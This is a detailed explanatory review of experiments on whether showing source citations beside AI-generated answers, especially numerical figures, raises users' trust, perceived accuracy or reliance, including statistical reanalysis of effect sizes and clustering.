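# Does showing data sources make people trust numbers produced by AI?

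## What a source can show about a number, and what "trust" means in these studies

AI chatbots and AI search engines often answer a question with a number, such as a price, a drug dose or a growth rate, and put a source citation beside it. A source citation is a visible link, numeral, label or icon that shows where the statement supposedly comes from. Designers add citations because they assume citations earn trust or help people judge whether an answer is right. Some experiments found that citations raised trust a little, others found no change, and few looked specifically at numbers.

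AI-written answers are now part of ordinary searching. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran 11,372 queries through Google in seven countries, and 42% of the queries run from the United States returned one. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI tools at least monthly, and 81% recalled receiving some false or inaccurate answers in the previous 30 days. Reviewing the chatbot's sources was among their three most common ways of checking answers.

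### From a figure to its source

A language model can take a figure from what it learned in training, copy it from a page it has just retrieved, or calculate it. What a citation can prove depends on which of these happened, and the user usually cannot tell which.

During training, a model stores information in its numerical weights, which serve as a kind of memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026), a paper on where models' answers come from, cites earlier findings that this memory is enough for popular subjects but fails for rare ones. Many statistics are rare in this sense. The office vacancy rate of one mid-sized city in 2019, for example, appears on far fewer web pages than the population of France.

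Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is meant to fill the gap. Usually, a search component finds relevant documents and the language model writes an answer from them, often with citations in the text (*How Do LLMs Cite?*, 2026). But the model may still answer from memory and add a citation that looks plausible. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) found that, on questions based on Wikipedia, roughly one citation in seven pointed to a source the model had not used. An earlier paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), put the share at up to 57%. The two rates come from different experiments, and both are for citations in general, not citations for figures specifically.

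Wallat and colleagues distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on that document to produce it. Correctness matters more to someone checking a number, because a page that gives the figure supports it however the model arrived at it. Unfaithful citation probably does harm indirectly, because a model that already has its number and then cites any page that looks close enough will sometimes pick one on the right topic with data from the last decade.

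Calculated figures are different because often no page contains them. For example, Warren and colleagues used a test question about the acceleration of a 2 kg block under a force of 4 newtons. The right answer, 2 metres per second squared, comes from dividing force by mass, while the wrong version multiplies them and gets 8. A link could support the formula, but not the arithmetic. Similarly, when a chatbot works out a growth rate from two years of sales, a link leads at best to the sales figures, and the reader has to do the division.

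An AI tool might state that 12.4% of adults in the fictional county of Tarnshire had diabetes in 2024, and link to a page of county health data. The link supports the figure only if the page exists and contains the figure. Some links lead to addresses that the model made up, and a general article on diabetes in Tarnshire doesn't support the figure if it gives no rate.

The number on the page must also mean the same thing as the number in the answer. The page might give 12.4 cases per 1,000 adults, which is a tenth of the claimed rate. Or it might give 12.4%, but for a different year, such as 2016, or only for adults over 45. A reader who searches the page for "12.4" will find it and may not notice that the unit, year or population is different. Finally, the page itself must be correct, and counties sometimes publish misprints.

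That makes six conditions. If each held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 74% of the time (0.95 to the sixth power). The 95% is made up, and real failures are unlikely to be independent, but adding conditions still creates more ways to fail.

An invalid citation is one that is broken, invented, irrelevant or does not support its statement. By this definition, the misprint is a valid citation for a false number. The reverse happens when a model gives a correct figure from memory and attaches a dead link. So a citation's validity and a figure's truth can vary separately. Li and Aral compared valid with invalid links, and Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, compared relevant links with random ones. Neither comparison made the answers less true, so both show how people respond to bad links but provide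 little evidence of whether people notice false numbers.

### Four things that go under the name of trust

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. The two often occur together, but a person may distrust a system and still have to use it, or think well of it and ignore its advice.

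A **trust rating** is a person's report, on a scale, of how much they trust an answer or a tool. Ding and colleagues used a single slider from 1 to 10, which started at 5, and participants had to move it before continuing. Li and Aral asked participants how much they agreed, on a seven-point scale, with five statements: that the response was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The answers were consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a usual maximum of 1, was above 0.87), so the researchers combined them into one score. A single question is quick but cannot show which aspect of trust has changed, and Ding and colleagues list it among their study's limitations. Participants in *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) instead began by choosing which response they found more trustworthy.

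**Perceived accuracy** is how correct a person thinks an answer is. Warren and colleagues measured it separately from trust, using one question for each on a five-point scale. The accuracy question was about "the response" on the screen, while the trust question was about "the responses from this AI chatbot", which is a judgement about the tool. A citation might well change one rating and not the other. Li and Aral's trust score, by contrast, includes accuracy as one of its five items. Two studies that report an effect on "trust" may therefore have measured different things.

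**Reliance** means acting on an AI answer, such as by adopting it as one's own. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. In the simplest test, researchers show people an AI answer and record whether they accept it. In 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, people answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could revise their answer. This lets researchers distinguish people who changed their answer because of the advice from people who already agreed with it. Researchers can then measure how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who start out right keep their answer despite wrong advice. When the answer is a number, they can also calculate the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves from their first estimate towards the AI's figure.

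**Trust calibration** is how closely trust follows correctness. Well-calibrated trust is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. A single rating can't capture this relation, yet *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much research measures trust as one overall self-report. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, add that calibration can be measured only if somebody knows which answers are correct. Somebody does for a recommended dose or last year's inflation rate, but nobody yet knows next year's inflation, so the concept is much harder to apply to a forecast of it. Researchers usually measure calibration through reliance, by comparing how often people accept right and wrong advice.

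### Ten figures, seven of them right

Suppose an AI tool gives a user ten figures, seven right and three wrong. Without sources, the user accepts five of the right figures and two of the wrong ones. With sources, the user opens the links, accepts all seven right figures and rejects all three wrong ones. The last column of the table shows a worse outcome, in which the user accepts all ten figures just because they come with links.

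| | No sources | Sources, and the user checks them | Sources, and the user accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures accepted | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Right figures accepted | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Wrong figures accepted (overreliance) | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Correct decisions | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Gap between acceptance of right and wrong figures | 5 points | 100 points | 0 points |

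Counting only acceptances would show no effect from checking the sources, since the user accepts seven figures of ten both times. Average trust ratings can also miss the change. If the user gives 8 out of 10 to every figure accepted and 3 to every figure rejected, the average is 6.5 with or without sources, even though calibration has gone from almost nil to perfect. Raees and Papangelis make the general point that the "agreement fraction", the share of decisions on which users go along with the AI, does not show whether they were right to do so.

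The last column shows how results can mislead even when a study tracks correctness. The user who accepts everything makes seven correct decisions, one more than the user without sources, despite no longer telling right answers from wrong ones. The gain comes only from the tool being right more often than not. A rise in overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that sources help people judge, unless the study also reports results for right and wrong answers separately.

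### Why a citation might matter, or might not

Ding and colleagues start from social proof, the idea that people are influenced by what others appear to endorse. A citation suggests that an outside source supports the answer. If that suggestion influences people, citations should increase trust, and relevant citations should increase it more than random ones. Ding and colleagues also expected trust to rise with the number of citations.

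Another account treats the link as a chance to check. It draws on the philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*, which defines trust as accepting vulnerability to others by giving them an opportunity to do harm, confident that they will not take it. Trust in this sense depends on the other's good will, while mere reliance does not. After a poisoning scare, shoppers may keep buying food from the same shop because they have to eat. Baier writes, "We can still rely where we no longer trust". Her 1991 Tanner Lectures, *Trust*, apply this idea to monitoring: "Trust is an alternative to vigilance". Trusting someone means leaving them some discretion and waiting for them to account for what they did.

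A chatbot has no good will in any ordinary sense, so a definition of trust that requires good will doesn't fit it. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, drop good will and keep the part about monitoring. In their account, "trust as anti-monitoring", trusting an AI system means relying on it with little or no supervision.

On this view, a link to a source is a way to monitor the tool, and a person who opens every link does not trust the tool at all. Ding and colleagues deal with this by making two predictions. Being able to check should raise trust, even in people who never do it, while actually checking should go with lower trust. People who checked did give lower ratings, but that is a correlation. They may have checked because they already had doubts, or the checking may have caused the doubts. Baier allowed for something like the second possibility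 between people when she called trust "a fragile plant, which may not endure inspection of its roots".

Li and Aral offer a less flattering explanation, which they call a "veneer of rigor": links raise trust simply because they look like scholarship. One of the eight people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed said of a link that "it makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". If this explanation is right, broken and invented links should raise trust as much as good ones, and links should raise trust in wrong figures as much as in right ones. Li and Aral did find that invalid links raised trust as much as valid ones. That result counts against versions of the other explanations that depend on the quality of the source, though it fits the idea that readers treat a link as an endorsement without checking it.

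People may also ignore citations. Another interviewee in Warren and colleagues' study said they would probably not click when in a rush, because of the extra work. In Łajewska and Balog's study, people largely ignored source attribution on subjective questions, but it had the strongest positive effect on trust in factual and technical contexts. Figures are mostly factual, so one would expect source attribution to have some effect on trust in them.

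Average trust ratings alone cannot show how people use sources. If ratings rise when sources are shown, the rise is equally consistent with endorsement, the chance to check and the surface cue. If ratings don't change, users may be indifferent to the sources, or they may be like the user in the table who checked every link and got all ten decisions right. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to compare valid with invalid links, record who opened them, and include some wrong answers.

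### The statistics, on one example

Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer, in either a right or a wrong version. Some saw an answer about labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. The right version gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice daily and the wrong one 500 mg. Others saw the acceleration problem or advice on a house plant.

Random assignment means that chance decided who saw which version. In a large sample, this makes the groups roughly similar in age, education and prior opinions of AI, so a difference in their ratings most likely comes from the version they saw.

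On the five-point accuracy scale, right answers averaged 3.776 and wrong answers 3.628. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if right and wrong answers actually drew the same ratings, was below 0.001. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. At that threshold, about one in twenty comparisons with no real difference will still appear significant. For example, Li and Aral compared their randomly assigned groups on 51 background characteristics and found significant differences on four, where chance alone would produce two or three.

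A confidence interval gives the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data. If about half of Warren and colleagues' participants saw right answers, the 95% interval around their difference of 0.148 points runs from roughly 0.10 to 0.20. Over many repeated studies, 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true difference. With only 30 people in each group, the same difference would have an interval from about −0.3 to 0.6. Because that interval includes zero, the result would be null, meaning that the difference is not statistically significant. A null result is not by itself evidence of no difference. How much it can show depends on the study's statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists.

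Effect size puts differences from different scales on a common footing. The usual measure, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, which is a measure of how widely individual ratings spread:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Warren and colleagues report that participants rated right answers as slightly more accurate than wrong ones, with an effect size (d) of 0.161. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random reader of a right answer would give a higher rating than a random reader of a wrong one about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. With thousands of participants, even a difference this small can be highly statistically significant. The difference in trust was smaller still, with a d of 0.084. When the researchers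 told participants whether the answer had been correct and asked about trust again, d rose to 1.935, or about 91 times in 100 by the same calculation.

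## Experiments in which citations raised trust ratings

Most of the evidence that citations raise trust ratings comes from two experiments, both begun in March 2024 with participants from Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. The gains were small. Citations raised trust by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale in Ding and colleagues' experiment, and by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale in Li and Aral's. The larger gain is less certain because the analysis treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people.

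### Self-chosen questions and numbered links

Ding and colleagues built a website where people could ask GPT-4 any question and get an answer cut to three sentences. On 13 March 2024, 303 participants each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each participant was randomly assigned to see zero, one or five citations with every answer. Participants were paid two dollars and took a median of 17 minutes.

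The citations appeared as numerals after the answer, and participants saw a web address only when they moved the mouse over a numeral. The site found the citations by sending the finished answer to Google as a search query and taking the top results. GPT-4 therefore had not used these pages to write the answer, and a "valid" citation was only a page that Google ranked highly for that text. The researchers do not report checking whether the pages supported the answers. In the random condition, the numerals led to pages that the site had found for other participants' questions.

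| Citations shown | Average trust rating | Standard deviation | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 2.46 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 2.26 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 2.22 | 1,017 |

Overall, participants rated answers with citations 0.41 points higher on trust than answers without them (Cohen's d of about 0.17). A random rating of a cited answer would be higher than a random rating of an uncited one about 55% of the time.

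Going from one citation to five added only 0.07 points, which was far from significant. Ding and colleagues suggest that one well-chosen citation may be enough to satisfy people.

Participants who saw citations also waited slightly longer for answers, because the citations had to be fetched. A delay might make an answer seem better researched, and this design cannot separate the delay's effect from that of the citations.

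The experiment provides little evidence about numbers specifically. The sample question on the site had a numerical answer (the distance from the Earth to the Moon), but the analysis did not separate numerical answers from others, and nobody scored the answers for correctness. The researchers used GPT-4 to label the questions by type. Answers to factual questions received trust ratings 0.37 points higher than other answers, a gap nearly as large as the one between cited and uncited answers. The researchers did not test whether citations raised trust in factual answers more than in other kinds.

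### Did random citations raise trust too?

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) write in the abstract of the published version of *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". If so, the mere appearance of a citation would be enough to raise trust, but their results only weakly support this claim.

The main evidence is a regression, a method that estimates the effect of each of several factors while holding the others constant. The factors were whether an answer had a citation, whether the citation was random, and seven characteristics of the participant, such as age and education. Having a citation added 0.394 points to the trust rating (standard error 0.091), and a random one took away 0.268 (standard error 0.087). The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance.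 Both estimates are more than three standard errors from zero, and about two is enough for statistical significance.

Both coefficients apply to an answer with a random citation, so its net gain over an answer with no citation is 0.394 − 0.268, or about 0.13 points. The paper gives no standard error for this gain. Based on the group sizes and the spread of the ratings, it should be about 0.11, so the gain is little more than one standard error from zero. The gain is not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with no gain or with a gain of 0.3.

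The coefficients also do not fit the averages in the table very well. Of the participants who saw citations, 44% saw random ones, so the regression implies that citations raised trust by about 0.28 points on average, but the table shows 0.41. The adjustment for participants' characteristics may explain the difference, or the analysis may have coded random citations differently than the paper describes. If the averages and the 0.268 gap are both right, random citations raised trust by about 0.26 points rather than 0.13. The data are public, so a reanalysis could settle this.

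The paper makes one direct comparison, between answers with random citations that participants checked by hovering over them and answers without citations. The average trust rating was 7.55 for the first group and 7.73 for the second, not a significant difference (p = 0.38). But participants chose which citations to check and may have picked answers they already doubted, so the two groups are not directly comparable. The comparison also cannot show how random citations affect readers who never check them.

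The penalty for random citations is hard to explain because participants rarely checked citations. Random and valid citations looked the same until a participant moved the mouse over a numeral, which happened for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, just under 10%. If participants checked random citations about as often as valid ones, each checked random answer would have had to lose about 2.7 points to pull the overall average down by 0.268. Those answers scored only about 0.6 points below the average cited answer. Distrust might have spread to later answers, but Ding and colleagues looked for a drop in ratings after a check and found none. So most of the gap between valid and random citations probably has some other cause. The obvious candidate is that the people in one group happened to be more generous raters than the people in the other.

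### Ten ratings from one person

Some people give nearly everything a 9, and others rarely go above 6, so ten ratings from one person contain less information than ten ratings from ten people. This similarity among one person's ratings is called clustering, and ignoring it makes results look more certain than they are.

The usual measure of clustering is the intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), which is the share of variation in ratings that comes from stable differences between people. If ρ is 0, two ratings by the same person are no more alike than two by different people. If ρ is 1, each person gives the same rating every time, so their second to tenth ratings add no information.

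Suppose each person gives m ratings, each with variance σ². If the ratings were independent, their sum would have a variance of mσ². But there are also m(m − 1) ordered pairs of ratings by the same person, and each pair adds ρσ². The total is mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², and dividing it by mσ² gives the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent ratings. Standard errors grow by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect. The formula applies when each person stays in one condition, as in this experiment. When people rate answers both with and without citations, differences in how generously they tend to rate largely cancel out of the comparison.

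Ding and colleagues published their commands for Stata, a statistics program. The commands do not cluster by participant, so Stata treated all 3,040 ratings as independent. The paper does not report ρ, so the table below shows how the results would change under several assumed values. The t-value is the coefficient divided by its standard error, and a result is significant if its t-value is above about 2 or below about −2.

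| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Independent ratings that 3,040 are worth | t-value, having a citation | t-value, citation being random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as published) | 1.0 | 3,040 | 4.3 | −3.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1,600 | 3.2 | −2.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 822 | 2.3 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 553 | 1.9 | −1.3 |

On these assumptions, the gain from having a citation stays significant until ρ reaches about 0.43. The penalty for a random citation stops being significant at about 0.16, which fits the suspicion that much of it is due to chance. Even the larger estimate of the gain from random citations, 0.26 points, is not significant if ρ is 0.3.

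Clustering also changes the comparison between one citation and five. With ρ at 0.3, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −0.3 to 0.45 points. That range includes 0.37, the number of points the first citation added, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the next four together add as much again.

Łajewska and Balog collected 300 comparisons in which workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk saw two AI answers, one of higher quality than the other, and chose the one they trusted more. The workers then saw the same pair with explanations and chose again. In 100 of the comparisons, the explanations were about sources. The better answer came with a list of supporting passages, and the weaker one with a notice that its origin was untraceable. Workers switched from the weaker answer to the better one in 23 of these 100 comparisons. Across all three types of explanation,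 they chose the better answer 165 times out of 300, up from 84 without explanations.

That is a much bigger change than in the citation experiments, but the notice was an explicit warning, and an ordinary chatbot does not attach one to its weaker answers. Only 21 workers took part, and the six who completed every task made 180 of the 300 comparisons. Because the workers contributed so unevenly, m in the design effect is about 22 rather than the simple average of 14. A ρ of 0.1 would make the 300 comparisons equivalent to about 100 independent ones. The paper reports proportions without significance tests, so it is hard to tell how far the result depends on those six people. One worker gave a reason that applies directly to figures: "Without citations, response B's numbers can't be verified".

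### Checking and lower trust

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 83 of the 197 participants who saw citations (42%) checked at least one. Participants who saw five citations were much more likely to do so than those who saw one (59 of 101, compared with 24 of 96). Five citations may make people more curious, but they also make it more likely that someone will move the mouse over one by accident. A check showed only a web address, and the paper has no data on how many people opened a page.

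Participants who trusted an answer less checked its citations more. The regression predicts 0.058 fewer checks for each extra point of trust, after adjusting for the participant's characteristics. It, too, does not account for clustering. In the abstract, the researchers say trust decreased "when participants checked the citations", but the correlation alone cannot show whether the checking or the lower trust came first.

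Some indirect evidence suggests that doubt came before checking. People who saw an irrelevant address did not rate later answers lower, as they should have if the address had damaged their trust in the chatbot. However, this analysis rests on few checks. People also did not check less as they moved through the ten questions, as they might have if early checks had reassured them. Men, liberals and city dwellers checked more often than others, so checking may be partly a habit that has little to do with the particular answer.

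*PaperTrail* (2026) reports evidence of the opposite effect. It describes an interface that breaks an AI answer about academic papers into separate claims and links each one to evidence in the source documents. People trusted the AI significantly less after using this interface than after using a baseline with standard citations, though their reliance on the answers did not change. Every participant used both, so the drop in trust can't come from sceptical people choosing to look at the evidence. Inspecting evidence can apparently lower trust by itself, at least when people see far more of it than a web address.

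### The same text with and without links

Li and Aral's experiment ran from 20 March to 2 April 2024 with 4,927 participants, matched to the US adult population on age, gender and ethnicity. Li and Aral registered their hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan in advance, which limits their freedom to pick a favourable result afterwards.

Every participant rated answers to the same nine search queries, in random order. Li and Aral had collected the answers in January 2024 from the Google feature now called AI Overviews. One group of 814 people saw the answers with the references removed, and another group of 785 saw them with clickable references. Because the text was otherwise identical, this comparison isolates the effect of the references better than one in which everybody asks different questions. The other four groups saw answers with other changes, such as highlighting of uncertain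 statements. All participants knew from the start that some information might be fictitious, which may have made them more cautious than ordinary searchers.

References raised the trust score by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale. The standard deviation was about 1.2, so Cohen's d is roughly 0.08. This means a randomly chosen rating of an answer with references would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of an answer without them about 52 times in 100. Willingness to share the answer with a friend rose by 0.121 points. By contrast, highlighting uncertain statements lowered trust by 0.157 points.

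Slightly more people dropped out of the group with references (4.2%) than the group without them (2.5%), but this is very unlikely to explain the result. To cancel the gain, the extra dropouts would have had to give ratings more than five points lower than everyone else's, on a scale that spans six points.

The main regression did not allow for clustering and gave p below 0.001. Li and Aral also used randomization inference, which handles clustering differently. They shuffled the group labels 500 times and calculated the difference between the groups each time, to see how large a difference chance alone could produce. About 3% of the shuffles gave a difference at least as large as the real one, so p = 0.03. This is still evidence that citations raised trust, but it is much weaker than the regression result.

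In the regression, people trusted the same text slightly more (0.043 points) when Li and Aral presented it as an ordinary Google result instead of an AI answer. That difference was statistically significant, but it too lost significance under randomization inference (p = 0.27).

The gap between the two methods also gives a rough estimate of how strongly one person's ratings cluster. The p-values from the shuffles imply standard errors about twice as large as those in the regression. With nine ratings per person, that corresponds to a ρ between 0.35 and 0.42. If ρ were 0.4 in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, the t-value for having a citation would be about 2.0, which is borderline significant. The true ρ there could well be lower, because their participants all asked different questions and gave a single rating for each answer, both of which would make one person's ratings less alike.

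### Three topics out of nine

The nine queries covered gun control, universal healthcare, immigration and jobs, civilian oversight of the police, taxes on the wealthy, policies against inflation, jobs replaced by AI, vaccines for adults, and the harm from climate change. References raised trust significantly on only three: police oversight, inflation policy and jobs replaced by AI.

References may also have had an effect on the other six topics. Each participant gave only one trust score per topic, and with groups of this size, a gain of 0.091 on a single topic would usually not be statistically significant. Li and Aral found that the effect varied between topics by more than chance would predict (p = 0.03 after correction for multiple tests), but the three topics share no obvious feature that would explain why references mattered more for them.

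Two of the answers were wrong when Google produced them. The answer on fighting inflation included policies for fighting deflation, such as higher government spending and lower taxes, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding the references still significantly raised trust in this answer. Anyone who opened the link would have had a good chance of noticing the mistake.

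The answer on vaccines recommended a tetanus booster every ten years for people aged 19 to 26, but the page it cited gave a much wider age range. This is the closest either experiment comes to showing users a wrong figure beside a source that could correct it. References did not significantly change trust in this answer. Readers who noticed the error should have trusted the answer less, so there is no sign that many noticed it. However, this is only one answer, and its error was in an age range rather than a statistic or a price.

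### One bad link per answer

Li and Aral prepared a second version of each of the other seven answers, with one invalid reference. The invalid link was broken in five answers and led to an irrelevant page in two. Each participant in the reference group saw invalid references in three of these seven answers, chosen at random. Because the same people rated answers with valid and invalid references, differences in how generously people rate affect this comparison much less.

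An invalid reference changed the trust score by −0.021 points (standard error 0.014), which was not significant under randomization inference (p = 0.41). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.03, so a single bad link probably does not cancel the whole gain of 0.091. Irrelevant links alone changed the score by −0.009, but only two answers had them, and the standard error of 0.066 makes the interval wide enough to include the loss of the entire gain. For figures, an irrelevant page is a more realistic problem than a dead link, because people can't tell that a page on the right topic has the wrong data unless they read it.

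A more basic limit of the test is that Li and Aral replaced only one link per answer with an invalid one, so participants had to click that particular link to notice the problem. People with references spent about six seconds longer on each page than people without them and made only about a third of a click more, so most of them probably never opened the bad link. Even on the first page, where participants spent the most time, an invalid link did not significantly lower trust.

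This is reasonable evidence that people fail to notice one bad link, but much weaker evidence that they would trust an answer with only bad links as much as a well-sourced one. Ding and colleagues replaced every link in the random condition, but they hid the addresses behind numerals. Neither experiment shows how people respond to sources that are all visibly wrong.

### Later versions and follow-up studies

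The paper by Ding and colleagues appeared in the proceedings of a major AI conference in April 2025, with the same results and the same claim about random citations as the preprint. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) repeat Li and Aral's result in *The Rise of AI Search*, which studies how often Google gives AI answers around the world and contains no new experiment on trust. They write that references raised trust "even when those links and citations were incorrect or hallucinated", but don't mention that the test replaced one link per answer.

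Aral and colleagues also stress that references raised trust more among people with less education and people outside the technology industry, and conclude that these groups are more vulnerable to errors in AI search. The original experiment did find those differences, but the comparison pooled valid and invalid references, so it doesn't show that these groups are worse at spotting invalid ones.

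Both experiments are more than two and a half years old, and AI search has since become far more common. When Aral and colleagues ran identical queries from the United States in 2024 and 2025, the share that returned an AI answer rose from 42% to 67%. In 2025, 92% of the AI answers to queries unrelated to Covid came with references. About a third of Li and Aral's participants had never used an AI search engine, so references in AI answers may have been new to many of them. The gain from references did not differ significantly between frequent and infrequent users of AI search, which suggests that familiarity matters little. But this finding compares different people at one time, so it can't show whether the effect changes for the same people after two years of seeing links under AI answers.

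Neither experiment seems to have been directly replicated. The closest follow-up to Ding and colleagues' work is *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025), in which citations had no significant effect on how 66 people rated chatbot answers to political questions. In a much larger experiment by Warren and colleagues, showing sources or the chatbot's confidence had only small effects.

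## Experiments in which sources changed little or nothing

Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 compared AI answers with and without sources and found no significant gain in trust, credibility or perceived accuracy. The largest, by Warren and colleagues, is the only one that included questions with numerical answers. None could reliably have detected a gain as small as the one Li and Aral found. The averages in the largest experiment suggest that sources helped slightly.

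### Six versions of a screenshot

Warren and colleagues ran their experiment in June 2025 with 5,151 participants from the online panel of the polling company YouGov. Each participant looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds and then rated it. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of labetalol, and the answer was either right or wrong. The wrong answers about acceleration and dose contained wrong numbers. For example, the wrong dose answer stated that some patients need up to 7,400 mg a day, instead of 2,400 mg.

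Each participant also saw one of six versions of the chat, assigned at random. One group saw only the conversation, and another saw source icons beneath the answer. Three groups saw how confident the chatbot was, one through a label (high or low), one through a more prominent chat bubble, and one through a percentage (85% or 30%). The sixth group saw source icons and a phrase expressing confidence or doubt, such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". The icons were part of a picture, so participants could not open the sources.

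The six groups differed in perceived accuracy by slightly more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.027), but the type of indicator explained only about 0.2% of the variation left after accounting for topic and correctness (partial eta squared = 0.002).

An overall test like this can show that some groups differ without showing which ones. Six groups make 15 pairs, and with that many comparisons some may look significant by chance, so Warren and colleagues set a stricter threshold for each pair. No pair met it. The two closest pairs compared answers with source icons, which averaged 3.79 on the five-point scale, to those with the confidence bubble (3.66, p = 0.067) and the percentage (3.66, p = 0.072).

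Source icons did better on the other ratings. Participants trusted the chatbot significantly more with icons than with a percentage (d = 0.157), and their overall impression of it was better with icons than with a percentage (d = 0.176) or a bubble (d = 0.2). However, these comparisons overstate the icons' advantage, because the confidence groups included people who saw a low-confidence version. Perceived accuracy averaged 3.77 for answers marked as high-confidence, almost the same as for answers with icons, and 3.62 for those marked as low-confidence. The icons therefore probably did no better than high-confidence markers alone.

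The topic affected trust more than the indicator did. Participants trusted the plant advice more than the drug dose (d = 0.254), and the physics answer more than the dose (d = 0.149). They were not very good at spotting errors on any topic. They rated wrong answers 3.63 on average, closer to "mostly accurate" than to "partially accurate", and right answers only slightly higher. Among people who saw some expression of confidence, this gap did not vary significantly by topic, so there is no sign that wrong numbers were easier or harder to spot than wrong plant advice.

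After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the differences in trust between indicators were no longer significant (p = 0.115), and indicators also had no significant effect on whether people would use or recommend the chatbot. Correctness now mattered far more than any indicator. People who already know that a dose is wrong learn nothing more from an icon beneath it, so this result doesn't show that the effect of sources wears off with time. In ordinary use, nobody reveals the right answer a minute later, so the ratings people gave before the researchers revealed it are more relevant.

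### Source icons compared with no indicator

The most useful comparison for judging the effect of sources is between icons and no indicator, and the difference was not significant for perceived accuracy or trust. Warren and colleagues show the no-indicator group's average only in a chart, but the other averages they report are enough for a rough estimate.

The test statistics imply that 4,107 of the 5,151 participants saw some expression of confidence. The other 1,044 saw either icons alone or no indicator, or about 520 in each group. If half the participants saw right answers, perceived accuracy averaged 3.702 among all participants and 3.696 among the 4,107, so it must have averaged about 3.73 among the other 1,044. Since the icon group averaged 3.794, the no-indicator group must have averaged about 3.66.

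On this estimate, icons raised perceived accuracy by about 0.13 points, a d of roughly 0.14. That is between the gains in trust that Li and Aral (0.08) and Ding and colleagues (0.17) found. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.25 points, so the difference would be just significant as a single comparison. It would have had to be about 0.16 points to be significant after correction for 15 comparisons. The estimate is sensitive to small errors, because a change of 0.001 in the average for all participants moves it by about 0.01. Even so, it looks more like a small gain than no effect.

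The corrected test was also unlikely to detect a gain of the size expected from the earlier experiments. Its chance of detecting a true effect was slightly under 50% if d was 0.17 and about 6% if d was 0.08.

There is even less evidence on wrong figures. Only about 170 people saw a wrong dose or acceleration with source icons alone, and about as many saw one without any indicator. A comparison of these two groups would have a margin of error of about ±0.2 points. The paper does not report this comparison, so even this large experiment does not show whether sources make a wrong number more believable.

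### Political answers with and without citations

*The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots*, published in the 2025 proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, tested the hypothesis that citations raise trust, and raise it most when an answer challenges what the reader already believes.

The researchers recruited 100 people through Prolific, removed those who failed attention checks or gave the same rating throughout, and analysed the 66 who described themselves as liberal or conservative. They set up six versions of the chatbot GPT-4o, which answered as a Democrat, an independent or a Republican, with either three citations or none. Each participant saw one screenshot from each version, each on a different topic: healthcare, the environment, gun laws, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, abortion or immigration. Participants rated their trust on a seven-point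 scale, with separate parts for the chatbot's performance (whether it is reliable and competent) and its morality (whether it is ethical, transparent and well-meaning).

Citations had no significant effect on trust in either performance or morality, and they did not raise trust in answers that challenged a participant's views significantly more than in other answers. Agreement with the participant's views mattered far more. Confirming answers scored 0.55 points higher than challenging ones on performance and 0.97 points higher on morality, and moderate answers did about as well as confirming ones.

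Unlike Ding and colleagues' analysis, this one allowed for some people giving higher ratings than others. But the sample was small, at 66 people, and each person gave only one rating for each combination of political slant and citations. If a person's ratings typically vary by about one point for unrelated reasons, the estimated effect of citations on challenging answers has a margin of error of about 0.34 points either way, which is larger than the 0.09-point gain Li and Aral found, also on a seven-point scale. The chatbots also wrote separate answers for the versions with and without citations, so the text differed as well as the citations.

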